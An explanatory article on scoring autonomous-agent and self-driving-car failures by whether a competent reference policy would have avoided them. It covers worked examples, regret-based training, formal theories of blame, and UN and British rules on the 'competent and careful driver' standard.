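# Scoring AI agent failures by avoidability

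## What does it mean to score an agent's failures by avoidability?

Avoidability scoring counts a failure against an AI agent only if a competent substitute in the same situation would have prevented it. Suppose an automated car approaches a lorry standing still a hundred metres ahead on a dry, straight road. The car has ample time to brake but does not, and it hits the lorry. Now suppose the same car is travelling at a steady speed when a car in the next lane, one metre away, swerves into it, too late for any braking or steering to take effect. A plain count of collisions would count each crash once, but a developer looking for something to repair would learn much more from the first.

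Simulator testing turns up both avoidable and unavoidable crashes. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested a planner, the part of an automated car's software that decides how to move, at simulated intersections. In one run, the car ahead stopped suddenly at a corner. The tested car braked, then started accelerating again and ran into it. Its planner reacted only to vehicles inside a fan-shaped area in front of the car, and that area was too narrow. A wider one should have prevented the crash, though it might also have changed how the car drove elsewhere. In another group of runs, a second car left its course for no apparent reason and headed straight for the tested car. The researchers classed all of these collisions as unavoidable and gave them lower priority for investigation.

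### Policies, scenarios and references

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. A car's driving software is a policy, and so is a language model that reads a web page and picks the next link to click. A scenario is one test situation, consisting of the starting state, the task, and how everything other than the agent behaves. For a car, this means the road, the starting positions and speeds, the destination, and what the other drivers will do. For a software agent that has to refund a customer's order, it means the contents of the shop's database, the instruction, and how the customer and software tools respond.

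A failure is any outcome the tester declared bad in advance, such as a collision or a refund to the wrong person. The cause does not matter at this stage, so a car has failed whether it drives into a parked lorry or another driver rams it.

To separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, the tester compares the agent with a reference policy in the same scenario. The reference policy might be a set of equations that imitate an alert human driver, a second program built only to avoid collisions, or a skilled clerk who attempts the same office task. If the agent fails and the reference policy does not, the failure counts as avoidable. If both fail, it counts as unavoidable. But a better policy might have succeeded, so "unavoidable" is too strong a word unless someone proves that no policy could have.

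An avoidability oracle is any procedure that assigns these labels. (Software testers use "oracle" for whatever decides whether a program's output is right.) Tran, Riviere and colleagues, in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, built one from the Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's model of a careful driver. Once this driver perceives a hazard, it takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk. The brakes begin to act 0.75 seconds later, and the driver then brakes hard. The oracle runs the model through a scenario and records whether it collides.

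In one set of scenarios from Tran and colleagues, an oncoming car makes a U-turn across the road. With the model driver at 20 km/h and the other car at 10 km/h, the two collide if the turn begins when they are 15 metres apart, but not if they are 16 metres apart. An agent's crash therefore counts as an avoidable failure in the 16-metre scenario but not in the 15-metre one. The model driver can only brake, and Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who also steered might avoid some of the collisions that the model driver cannot.

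### A worked example with 200 scenarios

In an invented test, a tester runs an agent and the reference policy through the same 200 scenarios. Both succeed in 150, both fail in 30, only the agent fails in 12, and only the reference policy fails in 8.

| | Reference succeeds | Reference fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent succeeds** | 150 | 8 | 158 |
| **Agent fails** | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| **Total** | 162 | 38 | 200 |

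Three rates follow from the table:

- The agent's raw failure rate, all its failures divided by all scenarios, is (12 + 30) / 200 = 42 / 200 = 21%.
- The reference policy's raw failure rate is (30 + 8) / 200 = 38 / 200 = 19%.
- The agent's avoidable-failure rate, its avoidable failures divided by the scenarios in which the reference policy succeeds, is 12 / (150 + 12) = 12 / 162 = 7.4%.

The 21% measures how often things go wrong when this agent does this work, which is what a passenger or an insurer wants to know. It is a good estimate only to the extent that the 200 scenarios resemble the agent's real work. The 19% measures how hard the test is for a competent policy. A raw failure rate of 21% would be alarming if the reference policy had failed in only 1% of scenarios, but it is much less alarming here. The 7.4% concerns the agent's own decisions. The agent failed in about one in fourteen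 of the scenarios where a competent policy would have succeeded.

An agent's avoidable-failure rate can't be calculated from the raw failure rates alone. Subtracting the reference's 19% from the agent's 21% gives a difference of two percentage points, but this offsets the 12 scenarios that only the agent failed against the 8 that only the reference failed. A second agent could fail alone in 4 scenarios, fail together with the reference in 38, and never succeed where the reference fails. The raw failure rates would again be 21% and 19%, but the second agent's avoidable-failure rate would be 4 / 162, or 2.5%, a third of the first agent's.

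The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose the tester adds 100 scenarios in which neither policy can succeed. The agent's raw failure rate rises to 142 / 300, or 47%, although the agent has not changed. Dividing the 12 avoidable failures by all 300 scenarios would make the agent seem to have improved, because that rate would fall from 6% to 4%. Dividing them by the 162 scenarios that the reference policy can handle keeps the rate at 7.4%.

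Counting only avoidable failures stops testers from padding the score with hopeless cases, but their other choices can still affect it. Tran and colleagues deliberately selected scenarios in which their reference policy, a model of a careful driver, narrowly avoids a collision. They tested eight driving systems: the open-source platform Autoware, a version of Autoware with an added emergency brake, and six agents that had learned to drive from data. Of 426 runs, 176 ended in a collision. Because the reference policy succeeds in every scenario, this 41% is both the raw failure rate and the avoidable-failure rate. It applies to emergencies near the limit of what the reference policy can handle, so it doesn't show how often the systems would crash on ordinary journeys.

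The failure counts from Nishiyama and colleagues also depend on the test. They tested the same planner at a crossing in two sets of 15,000 runs. The other cars followed similar driving policies in the first set and widely varying ones in the second. The planner failed 23 times in the first set and 235 times in the second, a tenfold rise. Unavoidable failures rose from 11 to 80. Avoidable failures rose more steeply, from 12 to 155, because the varied traffic exposed more of the planner's weaknesses. Comparing two agents by their avoidable failures therefore still requires testing both on the same scenarios.

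Their figures also measure something different from the 7.4% above. Nishiyama and colleagues checked for an alternative only in scenarios where the planner had failed, so nobody knows how many of the 15,000 scenarios a reference policy would have handled. The avoidable-failure rate needs that number as its denominator. Their method does give the avoidable share of all failures, which is 155 of 235, or 66%. In the invented test that share is 12 of 42, or 29%. The share is useful to an engineer who has to decide how many crash reports deserve a close reading, but it is a poor grade for an agent, because an agent whose only failure in 10,000 scenarios was avoidable has a share of 100%.

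The 8 scenarios that only the reference policy lost do not count toward the avoidable-failure rate, but they prove that a policy can succeed where the reference fails, so some of the 30 joint failures may also have been preventable. Suppose the tester uses a stronger reference that succeeds everywhere the old one did, in those 8 scenarios, and in 10 of the 30 joint failures. The agent's avoidable failures rise from 12 to 22, the denominator rises from 162 to 180, and the rate rises to 12.2%, even though the agent's behavior has not changed.

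### Where the idea came from

Vehicle regulators were sorting crashes by avoidability long before anyone tested AI agents. In a proposed rule on safety ratings for trucking companies, the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA, 1997) said it began using criteria for preventable accidents in the mid-1980s. It also reported complaints that the criteria were too subjective because the result depended on the judgment of the safety specialist who reviewed the company.

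The standard describes a reference policy in words. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) asks whether a driver "who exercises normal judgment and foresight" could have foreseen the accident and avoided it by steps within the driver's control. Those steps must not have risked another kind of mishap, so an accident does not count as preventable if the driver could only have avoided it by swerving and endangering another car. The agency applied the standard to companies that had lost a safety permit for hazardous materials because of a high crash rate. Such a company could contest the decision with compelling evidence that some of its crashes were not preventable.

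Preventability in this tradition is different from fault. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking quotes FMCSA's advice that who caused an accident and whether the driver could have avoided it are "entirely separate issues". For example, a lorry driver with the right of way may have plenty of time to stop for somebody who ignores it. If the driver carries on, the other party caused the crash, but the driver could still have prevented it. FMCSA's own examples of non-preventable accidents are more clear-cut, such as when a vehicle runs a red light and hits the lorry, or hits a lorry that is legally parked. If the reports leave any doubt, the agency says to treat the accident as preventable.

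For automated cars, regulators replaced the investigator's judgement with calculation. UN Regulation 157 (United Nations, 2020), in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and relies on mathematical models of a driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that these models separate scenarios where the system must avoid an accident from those where it can only make the accident less severe.

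A second source of the idea is software testing. To judge a program's output, a tester has to know what the right output would have been, and for many programs nobody does. Computer scientists call this the oracle problem. Tran and colleagues credit Calò and colleagues with connecting this problem to driving in 2020. A search program can find thousands of simulated collisions, but a collision doesn't by itself show a defect in the car's software.

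In *Debugging a Policy*, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues turned this into a general rule for testing policies. Earlier testers had looked for ways the surroundings could behave that would make a policy fail. Steinmetz and colleagues objected that the policy is not to blame if that behaviour makes failure unavoidable, and they reserved "bug" for situations in which some alternative policy does better. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) applied the rule to safety in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*. Their examples are much like the two crashes above, in that they count it as a bug when a car's policy decides to accelerate towards a wall, but not when an object crashes into the car.

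The rule is hard to apply because confirming a bug requires finding a better policy, and people often train an agent because the task is too large for a planning program to solve outright. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore accept oracles that confirm some bugs and miss others.

The two traditions can classify the same crash differently. If only a flawless driver could have prevented it, Steinmetz and colleagues would call it a bug, but an FMCSA investigator applying the standard of normal judgement would not call it preventable. The traditions also handle uncertain cases in opposite ways. The investigator counts them against the driver, whereas a bug stays unconfirmed if an oracle fails to find a better policy.

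The definitions leave open whether to score agents this way at all. In the invented test, avoidability scoring sets aside 30 of the agent's 42 failures. If those were crashes, people in the cars would have come to the same harm whichever label the tester used. The definitions also leave open how skilled the reference policy should be, what it may know, and when it should take control. Depending on those choices, the agent's score could be 7.4%, 12.2% or something else.

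## When exactly is a failure avoidable?

A failure is avoidable if the agent could have done something else that would have prevented it. There are at least four ways to make "could have done something else" precise, and the same failure can be avoidable under one and unavoidable under another.

Let F(p, s) equal 1 if policy p fails in scenario s, and 0 if it succeeds. Let a be the tested agent and r the reference policy, and suppose the agent has failed, so F(a, s) = 1.

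- Under the *some-policy* definition, the failure is avoidable if a permitted class of policies, Π, contains at least one policy p with F(p, s) = 0.
- Under the *fixed-reference* definition, it is avoidable if F(r, s) = 0. Only the one policy chosen in advance matters.
- Under the *other-settings* definition, it is avoidable if the same system would have succeeded with different settings. If θ stands for the agent's current settings, some other θ′ must give F(a with θ′, s) = 0.
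- The *failure-probability* definition compares chances instead of single outcomes. Let P(p) be the probability that p fails when the tester repeats the situation and draws everything random afresh. The agent fails avoidably if P(a) > P(r), and the difference P(a) − P(r) measures by how much.

Steinmetz and colleagues use the some-policy definition with a class that includes every possible policy. Nishiyama and colleagues rerun each crash with different planner settings, and separately with a fixed policy that always picks the action with the lowest estimated chance of a crash.

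An invented scenario shows how the labels can differ. The tested car follows a van at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The van changes lanes and reveals a stationary car 40 metres ahead. The tested car reacts after half a second, but a comfort setting limits its braking to 5 m/s². It travels 10 metres before braking and needs another 40 to stop, so it crashes. The reference policy brakes at 8 m/s² but takes one second to react. It needs 20 + 25 = 45 metres to stop, so it crashes too. With its braking limit raised to 8 m/s², the tested car would have stopped in 10 + 25 = 35 metres. The next lane is empty, and a policy that steered into it would also have avoided the crash.

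The failure is therefore avoidable under the some-policy and other-settings definitions and unavoidable under the fixed-reference definition. Other distances give other combinations:

| Distance to the stationary car | Some policy | Fixed reference | Other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 m | avoidable | unavoidable | unavoidable |
| 40 m | avoidable | unavoidable | avoidable |
| 47 m | avoidable | avoidable | avoidable |

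If the distance is fixed at 40 metres, both the agent and the reference are certain to crash, so there is no difference between them under the failure-probability definition. Suppose instead that the distance is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 60 metres. The agent crashes whenever it has less than 50 metres, which is two-thirds of the time, and the reference crashes whenever it has less than 45, which is half the time. The agent now fails more often than it should, even though the reference would not have prevented the crash at 40 metres.

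Under the some-policy definition, whether a failure is avoidable depends heavily on which policies the tester allows. The 33-metre crash becomes unavoidable if every allowed policy must keep the car in its lane. If there are no limits, almost every crash becomes avoidable, because one allowed policy is to never leave the garage. The tester has to exclude such policies or count failing to arrive as a failure.

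All four definitions judge a policy's behaviour over a whole run. Steinmetz and colleagues considered looking for individual bad decisions instead, but rejected the idea because a policy can fail without making any. For example, an agent might be in one of two connected rooms, each with its own exit. Walking into the other room is a reasonable first step from either room, since the agent can leave from there. But an agent that always walks into the other room never gets out.

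### What the agent could have known

Suppose an agent has to walk down one of two corridors to reach an exit. One corridor contains a pit, and the tester tosses a fair coin before each run to decide which. The corridors look identical, and the agent can't check for the pit before it chooses. Over 100 runs, an agent that always takes the right-hand corridor falls into the pit about 50 times.

No other policy can be expected to do better. A policy's observations are the same whether the pit is on the left or the right, so it goes left with the same probability q in both cases. Its chance of falling is ½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½, whatever q is.

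But the agent's score depends on the reference policy. The table's figures hold if the pit is on the right in exactly 50 of the 100 runs and the coin-tossing reference chooses correctly half the time.

| Reference policy | Reference's failures | Agent's failures labelled avoidable | Agent's avoidable-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows where the pit is | 0 | 50 of 50 | 50 / 100 = 50% |
| Always goes left | 50 | 50 of 50 | 50 / 50 = 100% |
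| Tosses a coin | 50 | 25 of 50 | 25 / 50 = 50% |
| Always goes right | 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 / 50 = 0% |

Compared with a policy that knows where the pit is, all 50 failures look like mistakes, but the agent could not have copied that policy. The permitted class should therefore contain only policies that choose their actions from what the agent could have observed, even if it didn't. If the agent carries a torch that would reveal the pit but never switches it on, the class should include a policy that uses the torch, and the 50 failures are avoidable.

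Restricting the reference's information solves only part of the problem. The policy that always goes left has no information about the pit, yet it still makes all the agent's failures look avoidable. If the tester swapped the two policies, the one that always goes left would get the 100% score. The some-policy definition has the same weakness when a tester applies it one run at a time, because for each run some permitted policy would have succeeded, even though no permitted policy succeeds in every run.

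Randomness in a policy can mislead in the same way. Suppose an agent slips at random in 10% of its runs, and the reference is an identical copy that slips independently. The copy succeeds in 90% of the runs in which the agent fails, so 90% of the agent's failures count as avoidable, even though the two are equally good. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so this error can affect the scores of agents built on them.

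Run-by-run comparison is fair when both policies could see everything that decided the outcome and neither acts at random, as when a lorry stands in plain view on a dry road. When luck or hidden facts decide the outcome, the tester needs to compare how often each policy fails over many runs. In the corridors, the agent and any reference without special knowledge each fail with probability one half, so the agent has no avoidable failures under the failure-probability definition.

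Comparing an agent's failure rate with the reference's takes many runs. The policies that always go left and always go right fail in opposite runs, and in about 27% of 100-run tests their failure counts would differ by more than ten by chance. An overall average can also hide real mistakes, since an agent that hits parked lorries but handles fog unusually well may fail as often as the reference. The tester can catch this by grouping runs that looked the same to the agent when it had to choose, and comparing failure probabilities within each group. The corridor runs all belong in one group, where the agent does no worse than the reference, while runs with a clearly visible lorry belong in another, where it does much worse.

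### Regret: how much better could the agent have done?

The four definitions treat a gentle bump and a fatal crash alike if both count as failures. Regret is a graded alternative. It is the best achievable result minus the agent's result:

Regret(a, s) = U(p\*, s) − U(a, s)

Here U(p, s) is the expected total reward of policy p in scenario s, and p\* is the best policy for that scenario. If the total reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and nothing is random, regret is 1 for a failure that some policy would have avoided and 0 otherwise.

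Regret is more informative when harm is measured more finely. In the 40-metre scenario, the tested car hits the stationary car at 36 km/h, the reference policy hits it at about 32 km/h, and the best policy doesn't hit it. If the reward is minus the impact speed, the agent's regret is 36 and the reference's is about 32. Under the fixed-reference definition, this crash is unavoidable. The regret values show that the agent did nearly as well as the reference, and that the reference did badly.

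Researchers have used regret mainly to train agents. An agent learns little from environments that are too easy or impossible, and designing good ones by hand takes a lot of work. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a method that generates environments automatically. It trains three programs together. A builder lays out a maze, and two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, try to solve it. The builder's reward is an estimate of the protagonist's regret, calculated as the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the protagonist's average score.

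If the builder walls off the goal, both agents score zero and the builder earns no reward. To earn one, it has to make mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so it has to find harder mazes as the protagonist improves. An older method rewards the builder for making the agent score badly, which encourages it to wall off the goal.

Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained agents on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials. Agents trained by the older method succeeded in 10%, and agents trained on random layouts never did. In a harder maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18% of trials, and neither of the other groups succeeded in any.

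They also proved that the policy with the smallest worst-case regret across all environments succeeds wherever success is possible, under two conditions. First, successes must score higher than failures, by a margin wider than the spread of scores within either group. Second, there must be a single policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. The two corridors violate the second condition, because success is possible in every run but no single policy achieves it in all of them.

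*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) examines how such cases affect training. In its example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for missing it. The best policy for each maze scores 1, while an agent that has to guess averages 0, so its regret stays at 1 however long it trains. In the example's ordinary mazes, success scores 0.9 and failure scores 0, so regret can't exceed 0.9. A builder that maximises regret therefore keeps choosing the T-shaped mazes, from which the agent has nothing left to learn, and neglects the ordinary ones. Beukman and colleagues propose holding the agent's behaviour fixed in the mazes where its regret can't fall further, then reducing its worst regret in the rest.

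A more practical difficulty is that the best achievable result is usually unknown. PAIRED uses the antagonist's score instead, but both agents may fail in a maze that a better agent could solve. The estimated regret is then zero, just as a joint failure counts as unavoidable when the reference policy is too weak. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related criticism that the antagonist can end up with nothing to learn from, which makes the regret estimate poor.

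Other methods estimate regret without an antagonist. One common formula subtracts the score the agent currently expects in an environment from its best past score there. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested this formula on 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. The estimate rose slightly with the robot's success rate and did not pick out layouts that the robot solved only some of the time. An agent trained with this estimate therefore spends much of its training on tasks it has already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues found that true regret worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it, so the problem was with the estimates.

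They suggest selecting environments by p(1 − p) instead, where p is the agent's success rate. This value is highest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it never succeeds. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* objects that this discards environments that are difficult but possible. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new regret estimate that is better at finding hard environments, but it also gives a score of zero to any environment where the agent has never succeeded, calling it "approximately unsolvable". That may be a sensible shortcut in training, where plenty of other environments are available, but it would be a bad way to score failures, because the agent's most consistent mistakes would all count as unavoidable.

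A tester who can check in advance that a layout is solvable does not need to estimate regret. For their final tests, Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random layouts known to be solvable, found the ones where each agent did worst, and reran the agent on those to measure its success rate.

### A driver can avoid a crash without being at fault for it

Fault and avoidability are separate questions, as the earlier case of the lorry driver with the right of way shows. A court decides fault by asking who breached a duty, whereas a tester judging whether a failure was avoidable asks what would have happened under another policy.

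*Representing Knowledge about Norms* (Kayser and Nouioua, 2006) gives rules for finding the cause of a crash from a driver's insurance report. The rules separate what each driver had to do from what the driver was able to do. Failing to meet a duty that the driver could have met is a basic anomaly, the kind that readers take to be the cause of the crash. If the driver could not have met the duty, the anomaly is a derived one, and the search for its origin continues further back.

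The first report in their collection comes from a driver who was turning right when an oncoming car, passing a parked vehicle, strayed into his lane. He was driving slowly and stopped at once. The other driver, Mr L, was going faster and couldn't stop, though he had a duty to, and he scraped along the first driver's bumper. When a duty is impossible to meet, the rules replace it with an earlier duty to do whatever would have made it possible, such as driving more slowly. Mr L could therefore be at fault for a crash that he could no longer avoid, the reverse of the lorry driver's case. Whether a test counts his failure as avoidable depends on how long before the crash the reference policy takes over.

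The distinction between fault and avoidability affects which crashes developers see. Corso and colleagues had earlier searched for planner failures using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of fixed conditions for deciding when an automated car is at fault. Nishiyama and colleagues argue that avoidability is more flexible and more relevant to testing. If a tester kept only the crashes that were the car's fault, a car could get a perfect score even if it drove into people who had no right of way.

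### Blame and the alternatives an agent had

Philosophers often hold that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Some formal theories of blame start from this principle. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) defines a group as blameable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the group had a strategy to prevent it. This is close to the some-policy definition of an avoidable failure and has the same problem with hidden information.

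*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) uses the example of a lorry whose brakes have failed as it approaches a junction. The driver of a crossing car can slow down or speed up. Only one of these will prevent a collision, and which one depends on the lorry's exact speed, which she doesn't know. She guesses wrong and the vehicles collide. She had a strategy that would have worked, but Naumov and Tao doubt that a court would hold her responsible. On their definition, she is to blame only if one strategy would have worked in every situation she couldn't tell apart from the real one. A self-driving car that received the lorry's speed by radio would be to blame for making the same choice.

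In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) judge responsibility in hindsight, using all the facts, and blame by what the agent knew when it acted. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman is fully responsible for the death, and the other nine are not responsible at all. But all ten share the blame equally, based on what they knew when they fired.

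Naumov and Tao's condition is strict. If an alternative would have cut the risk of a crash from 90% to 1%, it still wouldn't have worked for certain, so ignoring it brings no blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, use degrees of blame instead. For an action x and an alternative y, they calculate

δ = max(0, Pr(harm if x) − Pr(harm if y))

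and then multiply by (N − C) / N. C is the extra cost of y over x, or zero if y is no more costly, and N is a number larger than the cost of any available action. The degree of blame for x is the highest value that any alternative gives. In the corridors, going left and going right carry the same risk, so the degree of blame is zero.

The formula gives a degree of blame for each harm separately. Suppose six people are about to die, and pulling a lever would cut one person's risk of death to 0.2 but can't save the other five. If pulling the lever has zero cost, a bystander who doesn't pull it has a degree of blame of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for that person's death and zero for the other five. The cost term reduces blame when preventing the harm would have required a sacrifice, such as when a man could have saved a friend only by giving up his own life. The smaller N is, the more a given cost reduces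 the blame.

Somebody also has to decide which probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reject the agent's own beliefs in some cases. A drunk driver may think an accident unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities he or she should have had after reading the warning. The same reasoning applies to the agent that never switched on its torch.

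In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Córdoba and colleagues (2023) look for intention by comparing an agent's choices with the alternatives. They calculate the agent's scope of agency, which is its ability to influence whether an event happens. They see evidence that the agent intended the event if its scope was high and its choices were close to the best ones for bringing the event about. They model the situation as a Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the current state and each action changes the state with known probabilities. The result therefore depends on what the tester includes in the state. The agent seems to have complete control over whether it falls into the pit if the state includes the pit's position, but it has no influence if that position is left to chance.

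One objection to judging agents by their alternatives is that an agent can cause a harm that would have happened anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. If Suzy knows the bottle will break whatever she does, the formula gives her no blame, even though her rock broke it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat causation as a separate ingredient of moral responsibility. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) likewise requires that the action caused the outcome, and also that the agent was aware of its possible moral consequences.

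Avoidability scoring has the same gap. Suppose a software agent wrongly deletes a customer's record a minute before a faulty script would have deleted it. The reference policy leaves the record alone, but the script deletes it anyway. If failure means that the record is missing at the end, the agent and the reference policy both fail, so the agent's mistake counts as unavoidable. The tester can fix this by defining the failure as a wrongful deletion by the agent.

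Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise a problem about groups that is harder to fix. If every fisherman in a fleet expects the others to overfish, none of them can save the stock by holding back alone. Each has a very low degree of blame for the collapse, although the fleet could easily have prevented it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call this "somewhat disconcerting" and leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members. Similarly, a tester who replaces the agents in a team with the reference policy one at a time may find that no single replacement prevents the failure, even though replacing them all would.

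## How competent must the reference policy be?

A more competent reference policy succeeds in more scenarios, so more of an agent's failures usually count as avoidable. Regulators, manufacturers and the public have argued about how competent the reference policy should be for automated cars. Their proposals are each close to one of four standards: the average human driver, the competent and careful human driver, an idealised human who is never distracted, and the best automated system available.

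The earlier scenario, in which a van changes lanes and reveals a stationary car, shows how the levels differ. Suppose every driver is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes at 8 m/s², so braking takes 25 metres and only their reaction times differ. In this invented example, a competent and careful driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, the idealised human in 1 second, and the best system in 0.25 seconds. Four in five ordinary drivers also react in 1.5 seconds, and the fifth is looking at a phone and takes 3 seconds.

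| Reference | Distance needed to stop | Crashes it excuses |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 55 m for four drivers in five, 85 m for the fifth | All below 55 m, and a fifth of those between 55 m and 85 m |
| Competent and careful human | 55 m | All below 55 m |
| Idealised human | 45 m | All below 45 m |
| Best system available | 30 m | All below 30 m |

The average human is an awkward reference policy because nobody drives like the average. At 70 metres, four drivers in five stop and the fifth crashes, so the result is a probability rather than a label. The average suits comparisons over many runs or miles. It also excuses some failures that nobody would excuse in a person, since it includes people who drive drunk or distracted. The main argument for using it is that replacing average drivers with a system that beats them should make the roads safer. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026),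 a consultation paper from the British government's Department for Transport, "safer than the average human driver" was one of three standards put forward by the Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland.

The competent and careful driver is also human, and needs time to notice a hazard and brake. The driver is excused for a crash that happens within that time, but not for one caused by speeding or not looking. British law already judges people by this standard, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* points out. The UN's vehicle regulators and the British government support applying it to machines.

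The idealised human never gets tired or looks away, but still reacts at human speed. The Department for Transport reports that one operator compares its cars with such an "ideal human driver", and adds that under some definitions this may resemble a competent and careful one. The two differ slightly, because a careful driver may be checking a mirror when the hazard appears. Another of the Law Commissions' standards, a human driver "who does not cause a fault accident", sounds similar but depends on fault, so it could excuse a crash that somebody else caused even if an alert driver had time to stop.

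If the reference policy is the best system available, a failure is excused only when no existing system could have prevented it. Nobody in the Department for Transport's account of the British debate explicitly proposes this standard. The closest are respondents who called the "competent and careful" standard unambitious, given what automated vehicles can do.

### What the UN rules require

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), the rule for lane-keeping systems, uses more than one of these levels. An active system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The next sentence requires it to avoid any collision that "can be safely avoided without causing another one". Neither sentence mentions a human. Read literally, the second resembles the some-policy definition, with a condition much like the one FMCSA attaches to preventable lorry accidents.

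For a few scenarios, the regulation specifies numerically which collisions the system must avoid. The system must avoid a slower car that cuts in if the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time to collision exceeds a threshold based on the difference in speed. It must also avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h into the middle of the car's path.

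In situations for which the regulation gives no such numbers, the system must minimize the risks at least as well as a competent and careful driver could. An annex adds a third comparison, requiring manufacturers to show that the system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. Manual driving includes careless driving, so this standard is close to the average human driver. A system could meet it and still cause a crash that a careful driver would have prevented.

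The original Regulation 157 applies only at up to 60 km/h, on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two much broader rules, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which cover systems that do all of the driving within set conditions. The Department for Transport quotes the new regulation as requiring, "as a general concept", safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The system must also be free from unreasonable risk.

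The two texts have different legal force, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains on Mondaq. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU and Japan, and it binds the countries that apply it. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also covers the United States, China and Canada, and it is a shared technical standard that each country has to write into its own law. A country can decline, but according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, a country that can't incorporate the text must tell the World Forum why.

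Regulation 185 is also not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft and gave countries six months to object. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

### How can a manufacturer show that it meets the standard?

The term "competent and careful" leaves unspecified how quickly the driver reacts and how hard the driver brakes. The World Forum's working party on automated vehicles is drafting a guidance and interpretation document to help. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a proposal for the passage on the competent and careful driver, which the proposal calls a "technology-neutral comparator". Under the proposal, manufacturers should explain how they define and apply the concept, and take account of differences between countries. They may use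 one method or combine several, and no approach is presumed better.

The proposal gives examples of two kinds of method. One compares the system's performance with that of a reference driver, such as a model. If a manufacturer uses data on how people drive, it should select, process and interpret them appropriately. The other assesses the system's behaviour, much as a driving examiner would. The Dutch vehicle authority, for example, is considering a definition that requires the skill of someone who qualifies for training as a driving examiner. It would then compare the system's driving with human driving standards.

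Avoidability scoring needs labels that only a reference driver can supply. An examiner can observe that a car keeps its distance and signals clearly, but this doesn't show whether a good driver would have avoided a particular crash. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the guidance even if only one of them counts avoidable failures. Even if both used reference drivers, they would label some crashes differently if one chose a reaction time of 1 second and the other chose 1.5 seconds.

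The guidance may still change. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the working party asked in September 2026 for a revised draft to go to the World Forum in November. Adoption could follow in March 2027.

Before the vote, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most vehicles sold in the US, complained to NHTSA that the draft technical regulation's comparison with a human driver "lacks objective measurement criteria". US law requires safety standards to be stated in objective, measurable terms because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The Alliance supported adopting the regulation, but wanted performance measures and pass marks for specific scenarios instead of this comparison.

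The Alliance also opposed a clause under which the system's driving "shall not cause collisions". It argued that no driving system can meet such a rule, because sensors can be blocked, other road users are unpredictable, and every car needs time to react and distance to stop. It proposed a test of unreasonable risk that would allow for unavoidable collisions. That test would still need a reference, because whether a collision was unavoidable depends on whose reaction time the tester uses, and the industry's list of reasons doesn't include a figure.

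### Britain has chosen the lowest level its law allows

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers will use to decide whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The statement must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that road safety in Great Britain is better than it would have been without these vehicles.

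The first aim sets a minimum level of driving and allows a higher one. The second compares road safety with and without automated vehicles, so whether it is met depends on which drivers the vehicles replace. A car that drives as well as a careful person improves safety if it replaces a drunk driver, but not if it replaces an equally careful one.

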